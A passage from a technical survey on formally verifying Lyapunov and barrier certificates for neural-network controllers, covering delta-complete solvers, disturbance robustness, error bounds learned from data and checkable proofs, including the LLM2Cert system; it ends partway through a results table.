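Step 2 is a numerical search with a tolerance, and a careless choice of tolerance makes the procedure wrong. Suppose the inner search loosens the condition "V falls" by δ. It may then return an input under which V rises slightly. That input rules out no state, so step 3 removes nothing and the pruning stops. The outer search could then return delta-sat for a small box even though another input makes V fall quickly there.

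Kong and colleagues prevent this by first making the inner condition stricter. The inner search looks for an input with a Lie derivative of at most -ε, and solves this with a tolerance δ' smaller than ε. Both possible results are then reliable:

- If the search finds an input, the Lie derivative is at most -ε + δ', which is negative, so the input really refutes a state.
- If it finds none, the Lie derivative is above -ε for every input and every state in the box. Since ε is smaller than δ, every state in the box solves the delta-weakening.

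The three numbers must satisfy 0 < δ' < ε < δ. Kong and colleagues prove that the algorithm is delta-complete under this condition. In their experiments, they set ε to 0.99δ and δ' to 0.98δ.

For a control Lyapunov function, delta-sat means that at some state no input makes V fall faster than δ. In the running example, the fastest rate at which V can fall is 2|x| - 2x^2. With δ = 0.001, delta-sat is therefore correct for boxes that reach within about 0.0005 of |x| = 1 or of the origin.

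### What Kong and colleagues tested

None of their experiments has a control input. Most are optimisation problems, which have the same logical form: find an x such that f(x) ≤ f(y) for every y. The local optimiser sped up 21 of the 24 optimisation problems they list. On a standard test function with many local minima, solving the problem without the optimiser took 0.06 seconds in two dimensions and 8.2 seconds in four. With the optimiser, the four-dimensional problem took 0.19 seconds.

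The other two experiments search for a Lyapunov function. The solver looks for coefficients that satisfy the conditions at every state, so a single query does both the training and the checking. For a damped pendulum, it found the three coefficients of a quadratic V in 44 seconds, with δ = 0.05 and a hole of radius 0.1 in the unit disc. This approach is unlikely to replace training for neural networks, because the outer search would have to split boxes of hundreds of weights instead of three coefficients.

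The second system changes with time: x1' = x2 and x2' = -x2 - (2 + sin t)x1. The solver took 27 seconds to find

V = 90.28x1^2 + 54.70x1x2 + 50.54x2^2.

The query covered only times between 0.1 and 1. At t = π/2, outside that range, V rises at the state (0.4, -0.76), which lies in the checked disc. The solver's answer is correct for the query, but V does not prove that the system is stable.

### Neural control barrier functions with linear bounds

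Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, combine the choice between input limits with affine bounds. Their networks use tanh, and their program splits the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On each one it proceeds as follows:

1. Compute affine bounds on B and on every entry of its gradient, using McCormick envelopes one layer at a time.
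2. Replace f and g with first-order Taylor expansions, plus a proven bound on the remainder.
3. Bound ∇B · f, and for each input choose the limit that contributes more to the rate of B.
4. Add the results and αB. If the sum is provably non-negative, or B is provably negative, the simplex passes.
5. If opposite bounds prove a violation, reject the candidate. Otherwise cut the simplex across its longest edge and repeat.

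At unsafe states, the program only has to prove that B is negative. Vertovec and colleagues prefer simplices to boxes because the barrier condition mixes the state variables, so splitting along one coordinate at a time is less effective.

Step 3 needs care with signs. Suppose the coefficient of an input lies between -0.2 and 0.6 on the simplex, and the input can range from -1 to 1. An input of 1 then contributes at least -0.2 everywhere on the simplex, while an input of -1 guarantees only -0.6, because a negative input turns the coefficient's upper bound into a lower bound on the product. The best input at each individual state contributes at least 0, so using one input for the whole simplex gives a weaker bound. Smaller simplices remove most of this gap, because the coefficient changes sign on fewer of them.

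They verified all six of their networks, on a desktop computer with an older graphics card:

| System | State variables | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Simplices examined | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential and sine terms | 2 | 0 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| Oscillator with a cubic term | 2 | 0 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 0 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
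| Polynomial system | 2 | 0 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| Planar system | 2 | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not reported |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 1 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 36 min | not reported |

These smooth networks are large for a formal check. dReal took more than 300 times as long to check the same trained networks on the first two systems. But the first four systems have no control input, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods handle the choice of an input. The evidence for that is in the last two rows, where the cart and pole result shows that the number of regions still grows steeply with the state dimension.

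Here too, the proof covers a trajectory only while it stays in the checked region. In the planar system, x2' = -x2^2 + u2, with u2 at most 0.5. Once x2 is below about -0.71, it decreases for every allowed input, and the state leaves the region through its lower edge, even if B is non-negative there.

In *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) bounded the gradient for ReLU networks with limited inputs. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the usual linear bounds too loose for networks with activations such as tanh, and derived tighter ones from the exact shape of the activation function.

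### From an input at each state to a controller

A passed existence check does not supply a controller. For unlimited inputs, Eduardo Sontag gave a formula that turns a control Lyapunov function into one. With a single input, let a = ∇V · f and b = ∇V · g, and set

u = -(a + √(a^2 + b^4))/b where b ≠ 0, and u = 0 where b = 0.

The Lie derivative a + bu is then -√(a^2 + b^4), which is negative. In the running example this gives u = -(1 + √5)x, or about -3.24x, whose magnitude exceeds the limit of 1 when |x| is above 0.31. The proof that an input in [-1, 1] exists therefore does not show that this formula produces one. For barriers, engineers usually solve a small optimisation problem at each moment to find the allowed input closest to the one they would otherwise apply.

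The controller should also be continuous, since real actuators cannot change their output instantly and a discontinuous vector field may have no ordinary solutions. Zvi Artstein showed in 1983 that a control Lyapunov function guarantees a continuous controller away from the origin. Because the inequality is strict, an input that satisfies it at one state also satisfies it at nearby states. If the dynamics are affine in u and U is convex, a weighted average of inputs that satisfy the inequality also satisfies it, so the controller can blend the inputs chosen for neighbouring states, using weights that vary continuously with the state.

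This argument fails when the inequality holds without any margin, which the barrier condition allows. Consider

x1' = 0,
x2' = x1u - |x1|,

with u between -1 and 1 and B = x2. On the surface x2 = 0, the barrier condition requires u = 1 where x1 is positive and u = -1 where it is negative. Every state has a suitable input, but every controller that satisfies the condition jumps at x1 = 0. At the creases of a ReLU barrier, even a suitable input at each state on either side is not enough, as described earlier. Proving the condition with a fixed positive margin rules out the jump in this example and lets the blending argument work for smooth barriers.

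The origin is a separate problem because the check can pass even when no controller that is continuous there makes V decrease. For x' = x + x^2 u with unlimited input and V = x^2, the Lie derivative is 2x^2 + 2x^3 u. The input affects this derivative at every non-zero state, so the check passes on the whole line. But V decreases only if xu < -1, so the input's magnitude must exceed 100 at |x| = 0.01 and grow without limit as x approaches 0.

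A milder form of the same problem can go unnoticed when inputs are limited. In the running example, the vertex check allows full force up to the origin, so V can fall at the rate 2|x| - 2x^2. With δ = 0.001, a hole of only about 0.0005 is enough for the solver. But a controller that applies full force near the origin would switch constantly between -1 and 1, and a continuous controller must output zero at the origin. With the continuous controller u = -2x, V falls at the rate 2x^2, and the hole has to grow to about 0.022.

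*Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2024) uses a quadratic control Lyapunov function V_P near the origin and a neural network W further out, much as Liu and colleagues do for a fixed vector field. Sontag's formula then gives a controller for each function. Together, the controllers can steer every state in the verified sublevel set of W to the origin, but the input may jump when one replaces the other. It jumps at most once if the V_P controller stays in use after the switch, which is possible because V_P keeps decreasing and the state stays in V_P's sublevel set.

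Once the designer has written down a controller, the query again contains only "there is an x", and the earlier checks apply to the formula that will run. In the running example, let u be -2x, clipped to [-1, 1]. With this continuous controller, V decreases at every x with 0 < |x| < 1, which is the whole region that the vertex check certified. If a computer updates the input only at intervals, the check also needs the margin derived earlier for the time between samples.

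## Checking against disturbances and uncertain dynamics

No physical system follows its equations exactly. Wind pushes a drone, a load changes a robot's mass, and a model learned from data is slightly wrong almost everywhere. An engineer can represent such effects by a disturbance w in the dynamics,

x' = f(x, w),

where w may take any value in a set W and may change at every moment. A suitable control input only has to exist at each state, but nobody chooses the disturbance, so V has to fall for every w in W. A counterexample is therefore a state together with a disturbance:

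is there an x ≠ 0 in the region and a w in W with ∇V(x) · f(x, w) ≥ 0?

This query has no "for every" quantifier, so all the earlier checkers can take it as input. They search a box with one extra dimension for each component of w.

### The cubic example with a disturbance

Take x' = -x + x^3 + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and V = x^2. The Lie derivative is

-2x^2(1 - x^2) + 2xw.

The worst disturbance pushes away from the origin at full strength, so V decreases for every allowed w when |x| - |x|^3 is greater than 0.1. This holds for |x| between about 0.102 and 0.945. A trajectory starting in this range enters the interval [-0.102, 0.102] and stays there, but it need not reach 0. With constant w = 0.1, for example, it settles at x = 0.101. With the same w, a trajectory starting outside the range at x = 0.95 goes to infinity.

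The check therefore proves only practical stability. For some w, V increases inside the hole around the origin, so even an exact solver could not remove the hole. It could in the undisturbed example, where the hole came from numerical tolerance. With δ = 0.001, the hole must be slightly larger, with radius 0.11, to guarantee that dReal returns unsat.

A stronger disturbance narrows the range from both ends. When the bound on |w| reaches 0.385, the ends meet at |x| = 0.58 and the range is empty.

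Trajectories can still converge to 0 if the disturbance vanishes at the equilibrium. For example, suppose x' = -ax + x^3, where the coefficient a is uncertain but lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The Lie derivative of V(x) = x^2 is at most -2x^2(0.9 - x^2), which is negative for 0 < |x| < 0.948, so every trajectory that starts there converges to the origin.

If w is an unknown constant, the check can prove a weaker result than the one that actually holds. In the cubic example with |w| ≤ 0.1, each constant w shifts the equilibrium slightly, and nearby trajectories converge to the shifted equilibrium. V = x^2 cannot prove this convergence because its minimum stays at 0.

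The extra coordinates can be expensive, because they multiply the number of boxes just as extra state variables do. The user can avoid this when w is simply added to f(x). If w can be any vector of length at most e, the largest possible value of ∇V(x) · w is e|∇V(x)|, so the condition becomes

∇V(x) · f(x) + e|∇V(x)| < 0,

which contains only the state. If W is a polytope and the dynamics are affine in w, checking the vertices of W is enough. All of them must pass, whereas one suitable vertex is enough for a control input.

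### Barriers that tolerate disturbances

*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2020) defines a robust barrier function by requiring B to increase on the surface B = 0 under every added disturbance of length at most e. The condition on the surface is therefore ∇B(x) · f(x) > e|∇B(x)|. The paper calls this bound δ, but it changes the dynamics, whereas dReal's δ only loosens the formula.

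In the rotation example, B = 2 - x1^2 - x2^2 has a Lie derivative of 0.4 on the surface and a gradient of length 2.83, so it passes for every e below 0.141. More generally, B = c - x1^2 - x2^2 tolerates disturbances up to 0.1√c. This limit grows with the circle and approaches 0.2 as the circle approaches the unsafe set at radius 2. A candidate that fails the robust check may therefore pass if only its level is changed.

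Liu also proves a converse. Suppose the initial states remain safe under all disturbances up to e, the set of states they can reach is bounded, and its closure does not touch the closure of the unsafe set. Then a robust barrier function exists for every disturbance bound smaller than e. The proof builds it as c - V, where V is a Lyapunov function for the whole reachable set instead of a single equilibrium.

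The proof uses a smaller disturbance bound because the reachable set may not attract nearby states at the full bound. In his example x' = -x + x^2, a constant disturbance of 0.25 turns the right-hand side into (x - 0.5)^2. Trajectories from the initial interval [-0.1, 0.1] rise towards 0.5, but one that starts just above 0.5 goes to infinity.

### A condition for discrete time

For discrete time, Li and colleagues give a condition that alpha-beta-CROWN can check. Let f(x, w) be the next state, with the controller included, and let the function ψ(w) limit how much the disturbance w may add to V in one step. Every x in the state box B and every w in a second box must satisfy

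(V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) + ψ(w) and f(x, w) is in B), or V(x) > ρ, or ψ(w) > v.

Without the parts that contain ψ, this is essentially their earlier discrete-time condition. For every x in the sublevel set, V must shrink to (1 - κ)V(x) and the next state must stay in the box. The last alternative, ψ(w) > v, excludes disturbances that are too strong, so the allowed disturbances can form a disc, for example, even though the checker works on a box.

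The user must also choose ρ to be at least v/κ. A state with V ≤ ρ then has a next value of at most (1 - κ)ρ + v, which is at most ρ, so the set is forward invariant. Repeating the inequality shows that after t steps V is at most

(1 - κ)^t V(start) + v/κ.

The state therefore approaches the set V ≤ v/κ. It converges to the equilibrium if the disturbance is always zero and ψ(0) ≤ 0.

For example, let f(x, w) = x/2 + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, V = x^2 and κ = 0.5. The condition holds with ψ(w) = 3w^2, which gives v = 0.03. In the limit, V is then at most 0.06, so |x| is at most about 0.245. The best possible bound on |x| is 0.2, because a constant w of 0.1 holds the state at x = 0.2. Choosing ψ(w) = 2w^2 would prove that bound, but the condition would then hold with equality whenever x = 2w, and a numerical checker cannot finish at those points.

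With ψ(w) = 3w^2, equality remains only at x = w = 0. Adding a tolerance of 10^-6 to ψ makes the inequality strict there and raises the limit on V only slightly, from 0.06 to 0.060002.

### Input-to-state stability

A check with one fixed disturbance bound gives the same guarantee however weak the actual disturbance is. Input-to-state stability gives a guarantee that tightens as the disturbance weakens. It bounds the distance from the origin by the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting state and fades with time. The second is an increasing function of the largest disturbance and is zero when there is none, so a small disturbance has only a small lasting effect.

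*Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2023) uses the corresponding Lyapunov condition. V must decrease at a definite rate whenever |x| ≥ χ(s), where s is the largest size of the disturbance and χ is an increasing function with χ(0) = 0.

In the cubic example on -0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, the Lie derivative is at most -1.5x^2 + 2|x||w|. If |x| ≥ 2|w|, the second term is at most x^2, so V falls at a rate of at least 0.5x^2. Therefore χ(s) = 2s works for disturbances up to 0.25. Disturbances of at most 0.1 leave the state within about 0.2 of the origin in the long run, and disturbances of at most 0.001 leave it within about 0.002. The earlier check proved a tighter limit of 0.102 for |w| ≤ 0.1, but this condition also gives a limit for every smaller disturbance bound. The result is local, since trajectories that start beyond |x|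 = 1 can escape even without a disturbance.

### The margin that a model error requires

A modelling error can be treated as a disturbance too. Let φ(x) be a model of the closed-loop dynamics whose error is at most e at every state of the region. The true Lie derivative then exceeds the model's by at most e|∇V(x)|. If M is an upper bound on |∇V(x)| over the region, it is enough to prove that

∇V(x) · φ(x) < -eM.

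Using one M for the whole region simplifies the query but enlarges the hole. In the cubic example on -0.9 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, M is 1.8. With e = 0.01, V must fall at a rate above 0.018, which it does only for |x| above about 0.095. Using the actual gradient magnitude, 2|x|, in the query instead of M shrinks the hole to a radius of just over 0.01.

### Obtaining the error bound from samples

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, derive such an e for a system they observe only through data. They train one tanh network φ to predict x' from the state and the input, and a second, with six hidden neurons, to serve as V. Suppose every state-input pair is within distance s of a sample. Going from the pair to its nearest sample and back, three errors can add up:

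- the true dynamics change by at most K_f s, where K_f is their Lipschitz constant;
- at the sample, the model is wrong by at most α, the largest error measured at any sample;
- the model changes by at most K_φ s, where K_φ is its Lipschitz constant.

Therefore e = (K_f + K_φ)s + α. Zhou and colleagues compute K_φ with a program called LipSDP and confirm M with an SMT solver. dReal then checks that the Lie derivative under the model stays below -β, where β is greater than eM. They report these values for two systems (the eM column multiplies them out):

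| System | K_f | K_φ | s | α | M | eM | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path following | 45 | 108 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 4.43 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| Inverted pendulum | 33.2 | 633.8 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.51 | 0.0196 | 0.02 |

For the pendulum, about 83% of e comes from K_φ, because the trained network can be far steeper than the system it approximates. If K_φ were as small as K_f, the samples could be ten times further apart for the same e.

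The number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension n, which counts inputs as well as state variables. On a cube with side length L, a regular grid needs about

(L√n / (2s))^n

samples to put every point within s of one. For L = 2 and s = 0.001, that is 2 million samples for n = 2, 5 billion for n = 3 and 2 × 10^20 for n = 6. For a Van der Pol oscillator with no input, Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples on a square of side 3. A regular grid of that size gives s = 0.0007, while random samples would probably leave gaps about three times as wide.

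The path-following values are hard to reconcile with this count. The states fill a disc of radius 0.8 and the input ranges from -5 to 5. Covering this three-dimensional region with balls of radius 0.0001 takes at least 4.8 trillion samples, so the reported s probably does not hold for every state-input pair. The proof only needs the pairs that the final controller produces, but covering those still takes at least 64 million samples.

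### What the guarantee for an unknown system assumes

The guarantee that Zhou and colleagues prove also depends on four assumptions:

- The user knows K_f. Samples alone cannot supply it, because the dynamics may contain a narrow spike between them.
- The user knows the exact linearisation of the system at the origin.
- The excluded ball lies inside a region where a quadratic Lyapunov function already proves convergence. One sublevel set of V must fit inside the ball, and a larger one must enclose the ball without leaving that region.
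- The measurements contain no noise. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation. If the user has a bound on the noise, adding it to α would account for it.

The claim of convergence to the origin, rather than practical stability, depends on the assumption about the excluded ball. But neither the linearisation nor K_f determines how large the quadratic function's region is, because the slope of f may change abruptly close to the origin. The excluded ball is also not small. As written, the path-following query excludes a ball of radius 0.32 from a region of radius 0.8.

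Zhou and colleagues had simulated their data, so they could also test each V on the true equations, and they found it valid for all three systems.

### Uncertainty without a known source

Wei and colleagues make no assumption about where the model error comes from. Their true system is x' = f(x) + g(x)u, and the model replaces f and g with estimates. The disturbance d is the difference between the two right-hand sides and depends on the state and the input. They require the Lie derivative under the model to be at most -κ|x|^2. If κ|x|^2 exceeds M times the largest |d| by a suitable margin on the edge of a sublevel set, the true system cannot leave that set and is input-to-state stable with respect to d inside it. For κ = 0.1, M = 1 and an edge at distance 1 from the origin, |d| must stay below 0.1.

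The pendulum example starts from a poor model, with a mass of 0.8 kg instead of 1 kg and a length of 0.4 m instead of 0.5 m. These values make a given torque appear about twice as effective as it is. During training, a network learns a correction to the model from observed trajectories. An older method that relied on the initial model without the correction produced a region from which some trajectories diverged.

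dReal could not handle the full networks, which included three layers of 64 tanh neurons in V. For the pendulum, Wei and colleagues therefore used smaller networks: two layers in V and three each in the controller and the model correction. With δ = 0.001 and a hole of radius 0.3, dReal found no counterexample in a region that fills 34.6% of the state space. For the full networks, they had estimated a region of 37.4% from samples. They report no dReal check for their other two systems.

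Even for the smaller networks, dReal checked only the learned model. The query contains neither d nor a bound on it, so the conclusion about the real pendulum depends on the assumption that d is small enough.

### Robust Lyapunov-barrier certificates

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, put the error bound into the certificate itself. They start from the discrete-time certificate that Mandal and colleagues used, in which V falls by at least ε per step until the state reaches a goal. In the robust version, V must fall by that amount for every state y within e of the predicted next state g(x):

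V(x) - V(y) ≥ ε.

The conditions on the initial and unsafe states stay the same. If each actual next state is within e of the predicted one, the trajectory reaches the goal in a bounded number of steps without entering the unsafe set.

An ordinary certificate already has some robustness. If V falls by ε0 at each step and has Lipschitz constant L, an error of e can reduce the fall by at most Le, so the robust condition holds for every e below ε0/L. Wang and colleagues compare three ways to train for a larger e:

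- adversarial training, which searches around each next state for the y with the highest V and penalises any violation there;
- an extra margin of Le in the decrease condition at each sample;
- a penalty that keeps an upper bound on L, the product of the norms of the weight matrices, below a chosen limit.

Afterwards, the neural network verifier Marabou checks the robust conditions directly, and bisection finds the largest e that passes. The certificate networks have hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 ReLU neurons. The average results over five runs were:

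| Training | Inverted pendulum, 2 state variables | Spacecraft docking, 4 state variables |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0042 | 0.0086 |
| Adversarial | 0.0081 | 0.0124 |
| Extra margin | 0.0062 | 0.0154 |
| Limited Lipschitz constant | 0.0072 | 0.0163 |

The best method roughly doubles the certified error in both systems. The improvement of up to 4.6 times claimed in the abstract comes from a comparison in which ordinary training reached only 0.0015 on the pendulum. For the spacecraft, a velocity error of 0.0163 per step is about a fifth of the change that full thrust produces in one step.

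The direct check proves more than the Lipschitz argument would. Limiting L to 1 for the spacecraft guarantees only e = 0.005, because Wang and colleagues measure errors by the largest coordinate, which doubles the constant in four dimensions. The Lipschitz argument also doesn't cover errors that carry the state across the edge of the goal or unsafe set in these experiments, because V has fixed values on those sets and jumps at their edges, so no finite L applies there. A direct check of the adjusted V can cover such errors.

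Their simulations also show that random testing can miss failures. Random errors of up to 0.05 per step caused no failures in either system under any training method. But on the pendulum, errors of at most 0.01 made the ordinary controller fail in 61% of runs when they were chosen to raise V as much as possible.

The certificate covers only errors in the next state. A sensor error instead changes the input that the controller chooses. To include it, the user would have to bound how far that change can move the next state.

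### Proved, assumed and statistical bounds

Each of these checks proves that the system behaves as claimed if the disturbance or model error stays within the bound. The user needs a separate reason to believe that the bound holds.

Sometimes the bound is itself proved. For example, the affine envelopes that Wu and colleagues compute for their mixed-integer programs follow from the model's equations. The formula that Zhou and colleagues use for e is also proved, but it relies on an assumed K_f. Li, Wei and Wang and their colleagues assume their limits, which an engineer might justify from the strongest expected wind or a manufacturer's tolerances.

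Testing a model at random states gives a statistical bound on its error. If N tests find no error above e, then with 95% confidence the error exceeds e on at most about 3/N of the region. After 9 million tests on a square of side 3, the states where the error exceeds e could still fill a square of side 0.0017. Trajectories can pass through that square, and V may rise there, so a statistical bound cannot replace one that holds at every state.

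Gaussian-process models, which estimate an unknown function together with its uncertainty, can provide a bound that holds at all states at once with high probability. Zhou and colleagues prefer worst-case bounds to this kind of guarantee. The stated probability holds only under assumptions about how smooth the unknown function is.

Random disturbances are a further difficulty because forward invariance must hold for unlimited time. If w has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding its bound at each step, and the system takes 20 steps per second, w will exceed the bound about once every 14 hours on average.

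## Producing proofs that a separate program can check

A user can confirm a counterexample by evaluating the inequality at that point, but an unsat answer provides no point to check. The user has to trust that the solver covered the whole region and rounded every bound in the right direction, and that neither the solver nor any library it calls contains programming errors.

The math functions a solver relies on can return wrong values. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* reports that the standard C library in Ubuntu 12.10, when rounding upwards, returned a value above 10^53 for sin(-2.437592), whose true value is about -0.65. If such an error made an upper bound too low, the solver could discard a box that contains a counterexample.

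Users don't have to trust a solver as much if it writes a proof, which is a record of its search detailed enough for a small program to confirm every step. The checker doesn't search, so it can be much simpler than the solver. If an error in the solver leads to a wrong step, the proof fails the check.

### Proof trees from interval search

An interval search already has the structure of a proof, because it splits boxes or prunes parts of them until it has discarded every piece. dReal's proofs record this search as a tree whose root is the claim that the whole region contains no counterexample. Each split divides a claim about one box into claims about two smaller boxes, and each leaf is a box that the solver discarded. Pruning counts as a split in which the solver discards one of the two pieces immediately.

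The checker has to confirm two kinds of facts:

- the two smaller boxes together cover the larger one, which only requires comparing their endpoints,
- no state in a leaf's box satisfies the constraints, which the checker tests with simple interval arithmetic.

In the cubic example with V = x^2, the earlier search, which used only splitting, produces a proof with seven splits and eight leaves. One leaf is the interval from 0.2475 to 0.465. On this interval, the Lie derivative, -2x^2 + 2x^4, is at most -2(0.2475)^2 + 2(0.465)^4, or about -0.029, so the leaf contains no counterexample.

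Solvers also use pruning methods that simple interval arithmetic cannot reproduce. If the proof in this example recorded the pruning of the whole region, 0.03 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, as one leaf, the checker would compute an upper bound of 1.31 and could not confirm the pruning. In such cases, dReal's checker halves the box and sends both halves back to the solver, which returns a more detailed proof for each, but this exchange may never end.

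Gao, Kong and Clarke tested the method on 916 inequalities from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of equal spheres. With five minutes for each, dReal returned unsat for 107, and the checker confirmed 72 of those answers. Three of the formulas, each with six variables, show how much the work can vary:

| Formula | Arithmetic operations | Solving time | Lines of proof | Checking time |
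|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 36 | 1.74 s | 2,145,155 | 204 s |
| 760 | 2,767 | 0.14 s | 711 | 21 s |
| 498 | 573 | 0.01 s | 11 | unfinished after 300 s |

The last proof was short because the solver relied mostly on pruning, and the checker generated 8,191 subproblems trying to reproduce that pruning. None of these formulas contains a neural network. A formula containing a trained network repeats its variables far more often, so its proof would probably be longer.

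Gao (2014), in *Descriptive Control Theory*, called proof production an important feature of dReal. An older dReal documentation page describes a `--proof` option and a script that checks the result, and 2016 slides by Zufferey link that page with dReal 3. The command-line options listed for the current version, dReal 4, include none for producing proofs, so anyone who uses it to check a certificate apparently has to trust the solver.

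### Farkas multipliers for ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, the leaves of a proof can be even simpler. Once a branch has fixed enough neurons as on or off, only linear constraints remain, and the solver closes the branch by showing that no point satisfies all of them.

Farkas' lemma applies to a system of linear constraints, with each inequality written as "expression ≥ 0". It states that the system has no solution exactly when some non-negative multipliers make the weighted sum of the expressions a negative constant. Such multipliers rule out a solution because every expression would be non-negative there, and so would the weighted sum. If a constraint is an equation, its multiplier may have either sign.

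For example, take V = |x| in discrete time with next state x/2, and suppose V must fall by more than 0.01 wherever 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. A counterexample with positive x would satisfy

x - 0.1 ≥ 0 and 0.01 - x/2 ≥ 0.

Adding half the first expression to the second gives -0.04, so there is no such x. For negative x, the constraints are -x - 0.1 ≥ 0 and 0.01 + x/2 ≥ 0, and the same multipliers give -0.04. The complete proof is one split and the multipliers 1/2 and 1 for each branch.

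A linear-programming solver can produce multipliers as a by-product of its search. A separate program can then check them without a solver, using only multiplication and addition, which a computer can do exactly with fractions.

The neural network verifier Marabou writes proofs of this kind, but its own checker is a C++ program that nobody has proved correct. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, replaced it with one that has such a proof. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the program that runs is also the one in the theorem. The checker walks through the tree as follows:

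1. At a split on a neuron, confirm that the neuron is in the network, and set the limits for the "on" and "off" branches.
2. Check both branches with their new limits.
3. At a leaf, form the weighted sum and confirm that it is negative everywhere within the current limits.

Desmartin and colleagues proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the original query has no solution. Their proof starts at the leaves, using the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, and works up the tree. At each split, any solution would have to lie in one of the two branches. The harder direction of the lemma, that suitable multipliers always exist, affects only whether Marabou can produce a proof.

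The Imandra checker accepted all 456 test proofs, which came from two networks with 137 and 32 ReLU neurons. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds on average to solve a query. Marabou's own checker took at most 0.03 seconds on average, while the Imandra checker took about 25 seconds. Exact arithmetic explains some of the difference, and Desmartin and colleagues also attribute some of it to storing the data in simple lists. They left out proofs larger than 5 megabytes and switched off some of Marabou's optimisations, so these times are weak evidence of performance on larger networks.

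*Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a modern SAT solver and writes the proofs in Alethe, a standard format that several independent checkers can read. In tests on networks with 64 to 1,024 neurons, the independent checker Carcara accepted more than 99.9% of the proofs. Carcara uses exact arithmetic but has not itself been proved correct. If rounding errors spoil a set of multipliers, Picid marks that step as a "hole", meaning that it is unproved.

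Picid returned a wrong result for one query. The user could see from the proof which steps might have caused the error, and would have had no such warning without the proof.

### What gradients and nonlinear dynamics would add

Marabou's proofs are about a network's outputs, so they suit discrete-time conditions with piecewise-affine dynamics. A continuous-time proof would also have to handle the gradient of V and, usually, nonlinear functions in the dynamics f.

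The gradient is the easier part for a ReLU network, because a checker can compute it exactly on each activation region by multiplying weight matrices. If the dynamics f are affine, Farkas multipliers can then prove the sign of the Lie derivative.

For nonlinear dynamics, the proof would also have to justify every linear bound that replaces a nonlinear function. In the cubic example with V = |x|, the bound -x + x^3 ≤ -0.19x holds on [0, 0.9] because the difference between the two sides is a product of non-negative factors:

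0.81x - x^3 = x(0.9 - x)(0.9 + x).

A counterexample x between 0.03 and 0.9, with Lie derivative r, would satisfy r ≥ 0, -0.19x - r ≥ 0 and x - 0.03 ≥ 0. Multiplying these inequalities by 1, 1 and 0.19 and adding them gives -0.0057 ≥ 0, which is false, so no such counterexample exists. For a sine or tanh, the justification would need general facts about the function's curvature, which someone would have to prove once in a theorem prover.

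A mixed-integer solver's search could be recorded in the same way, since each branch it drops also has a linear program with no solution that could change the result. Exact multipliers would remove the dependence on the solver's tolerances, but the proof would also have to justify any constraints that the solver adds or simplifies. For linear bound propagation, the proof would list the boxes and the line chosen for each operation. Isac and colleagues write that only a handful of neural network verifiers produce proofs.

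A general SMT solver does not supply the missing proofs either. cvc5's *Proof format* page lists linear but not nonlinear arithmetic among the theories its Alethe proofs cover. That excludes even the Lie derivative of x^2 in the cubic example, which is nonlinear.

### Writing the proof in Lean

A person or a program can also prove the inequality directly in a proof assistant like Lean. Lean accepts a theorem only after its kernel, a small program, has confirmed every step, so the proof can come from an unreliable author, such as a language model.

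LLM2Cert, the October 2026 system from Cao and colleagues, does this for both layers of soundness described at the start. Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that the certificate conditions imply stability or safety, and those theorems apply to every system. For each new system, a language model proposes a certificate and, if necessary, a controller. The program turns these into separate inequalities, called obligations, and sends each to an SMT solver or to Lean. Obligations that the solvers do not resolve also go to Lean, where a second agent tries to write a proof.

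This agent cannot change the statement it has to prove. If Lean rejects a proof, the agent receives the error, its location and any library theorems with similar names, and tries again. LLM2Cert also rejects proofs that contain placeholders or assume extra axioms.

### The cosine example

The two-dimensional system with the cosine, mentioned at the start, shows what such a proof looks like. The barrier is B = 1 - x1^2 - x2^2, and with the proposed controller its Lie derivative is

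2x1^2/(1 + x1^2) + 2x2^2/(1 + x2^2) + (0.2x1^2 - 1.4)x1x2 + 0.4(1 + cos x1)x2^2.

It has to be positive on the circle x1^2 + x2^2 = 1. The proof bounds the terms in turn:

- Neither square exceeds 1, so the first two terms are at least x1^2 and x2^2, which add up to 1.
- The factor in brackets lies between -1.4 and -1.2, and |x1x2| is at most 1/2, so the third term is at least -0.7.
- The cosine is at least -1, so the last term cannot be negative.

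The Lie derivative is therefore at least 0.3. Lean accepted the agent's third attempt, after rejecting one for a theorem name that doesn't exist and another for a mismatched argument.

The proof is clean, but the example is weak evidence that solvers are not enough on their own. LLM2Cert did not try dReal because the stated domain was the whole plane and dReal requires bounded variables. Both variables already lie between -1 and 1 on the circle, so adding those bounds would not change the obligation. With δ = 0.001, a delta-complete solver would then have to return unsat, because the margin of 0.3 is far larger than δ.

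### What LLM2Cert's results rest on

Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems, 80 of them from the literature and the rest extended or new. It verified 81. They then fixed those 81 certificates and gave the same obligations to the solvers alone and to Lean alone:

| Dynamics | Certificates | Solvers alone | Lean alone |
|---|---|---|---|
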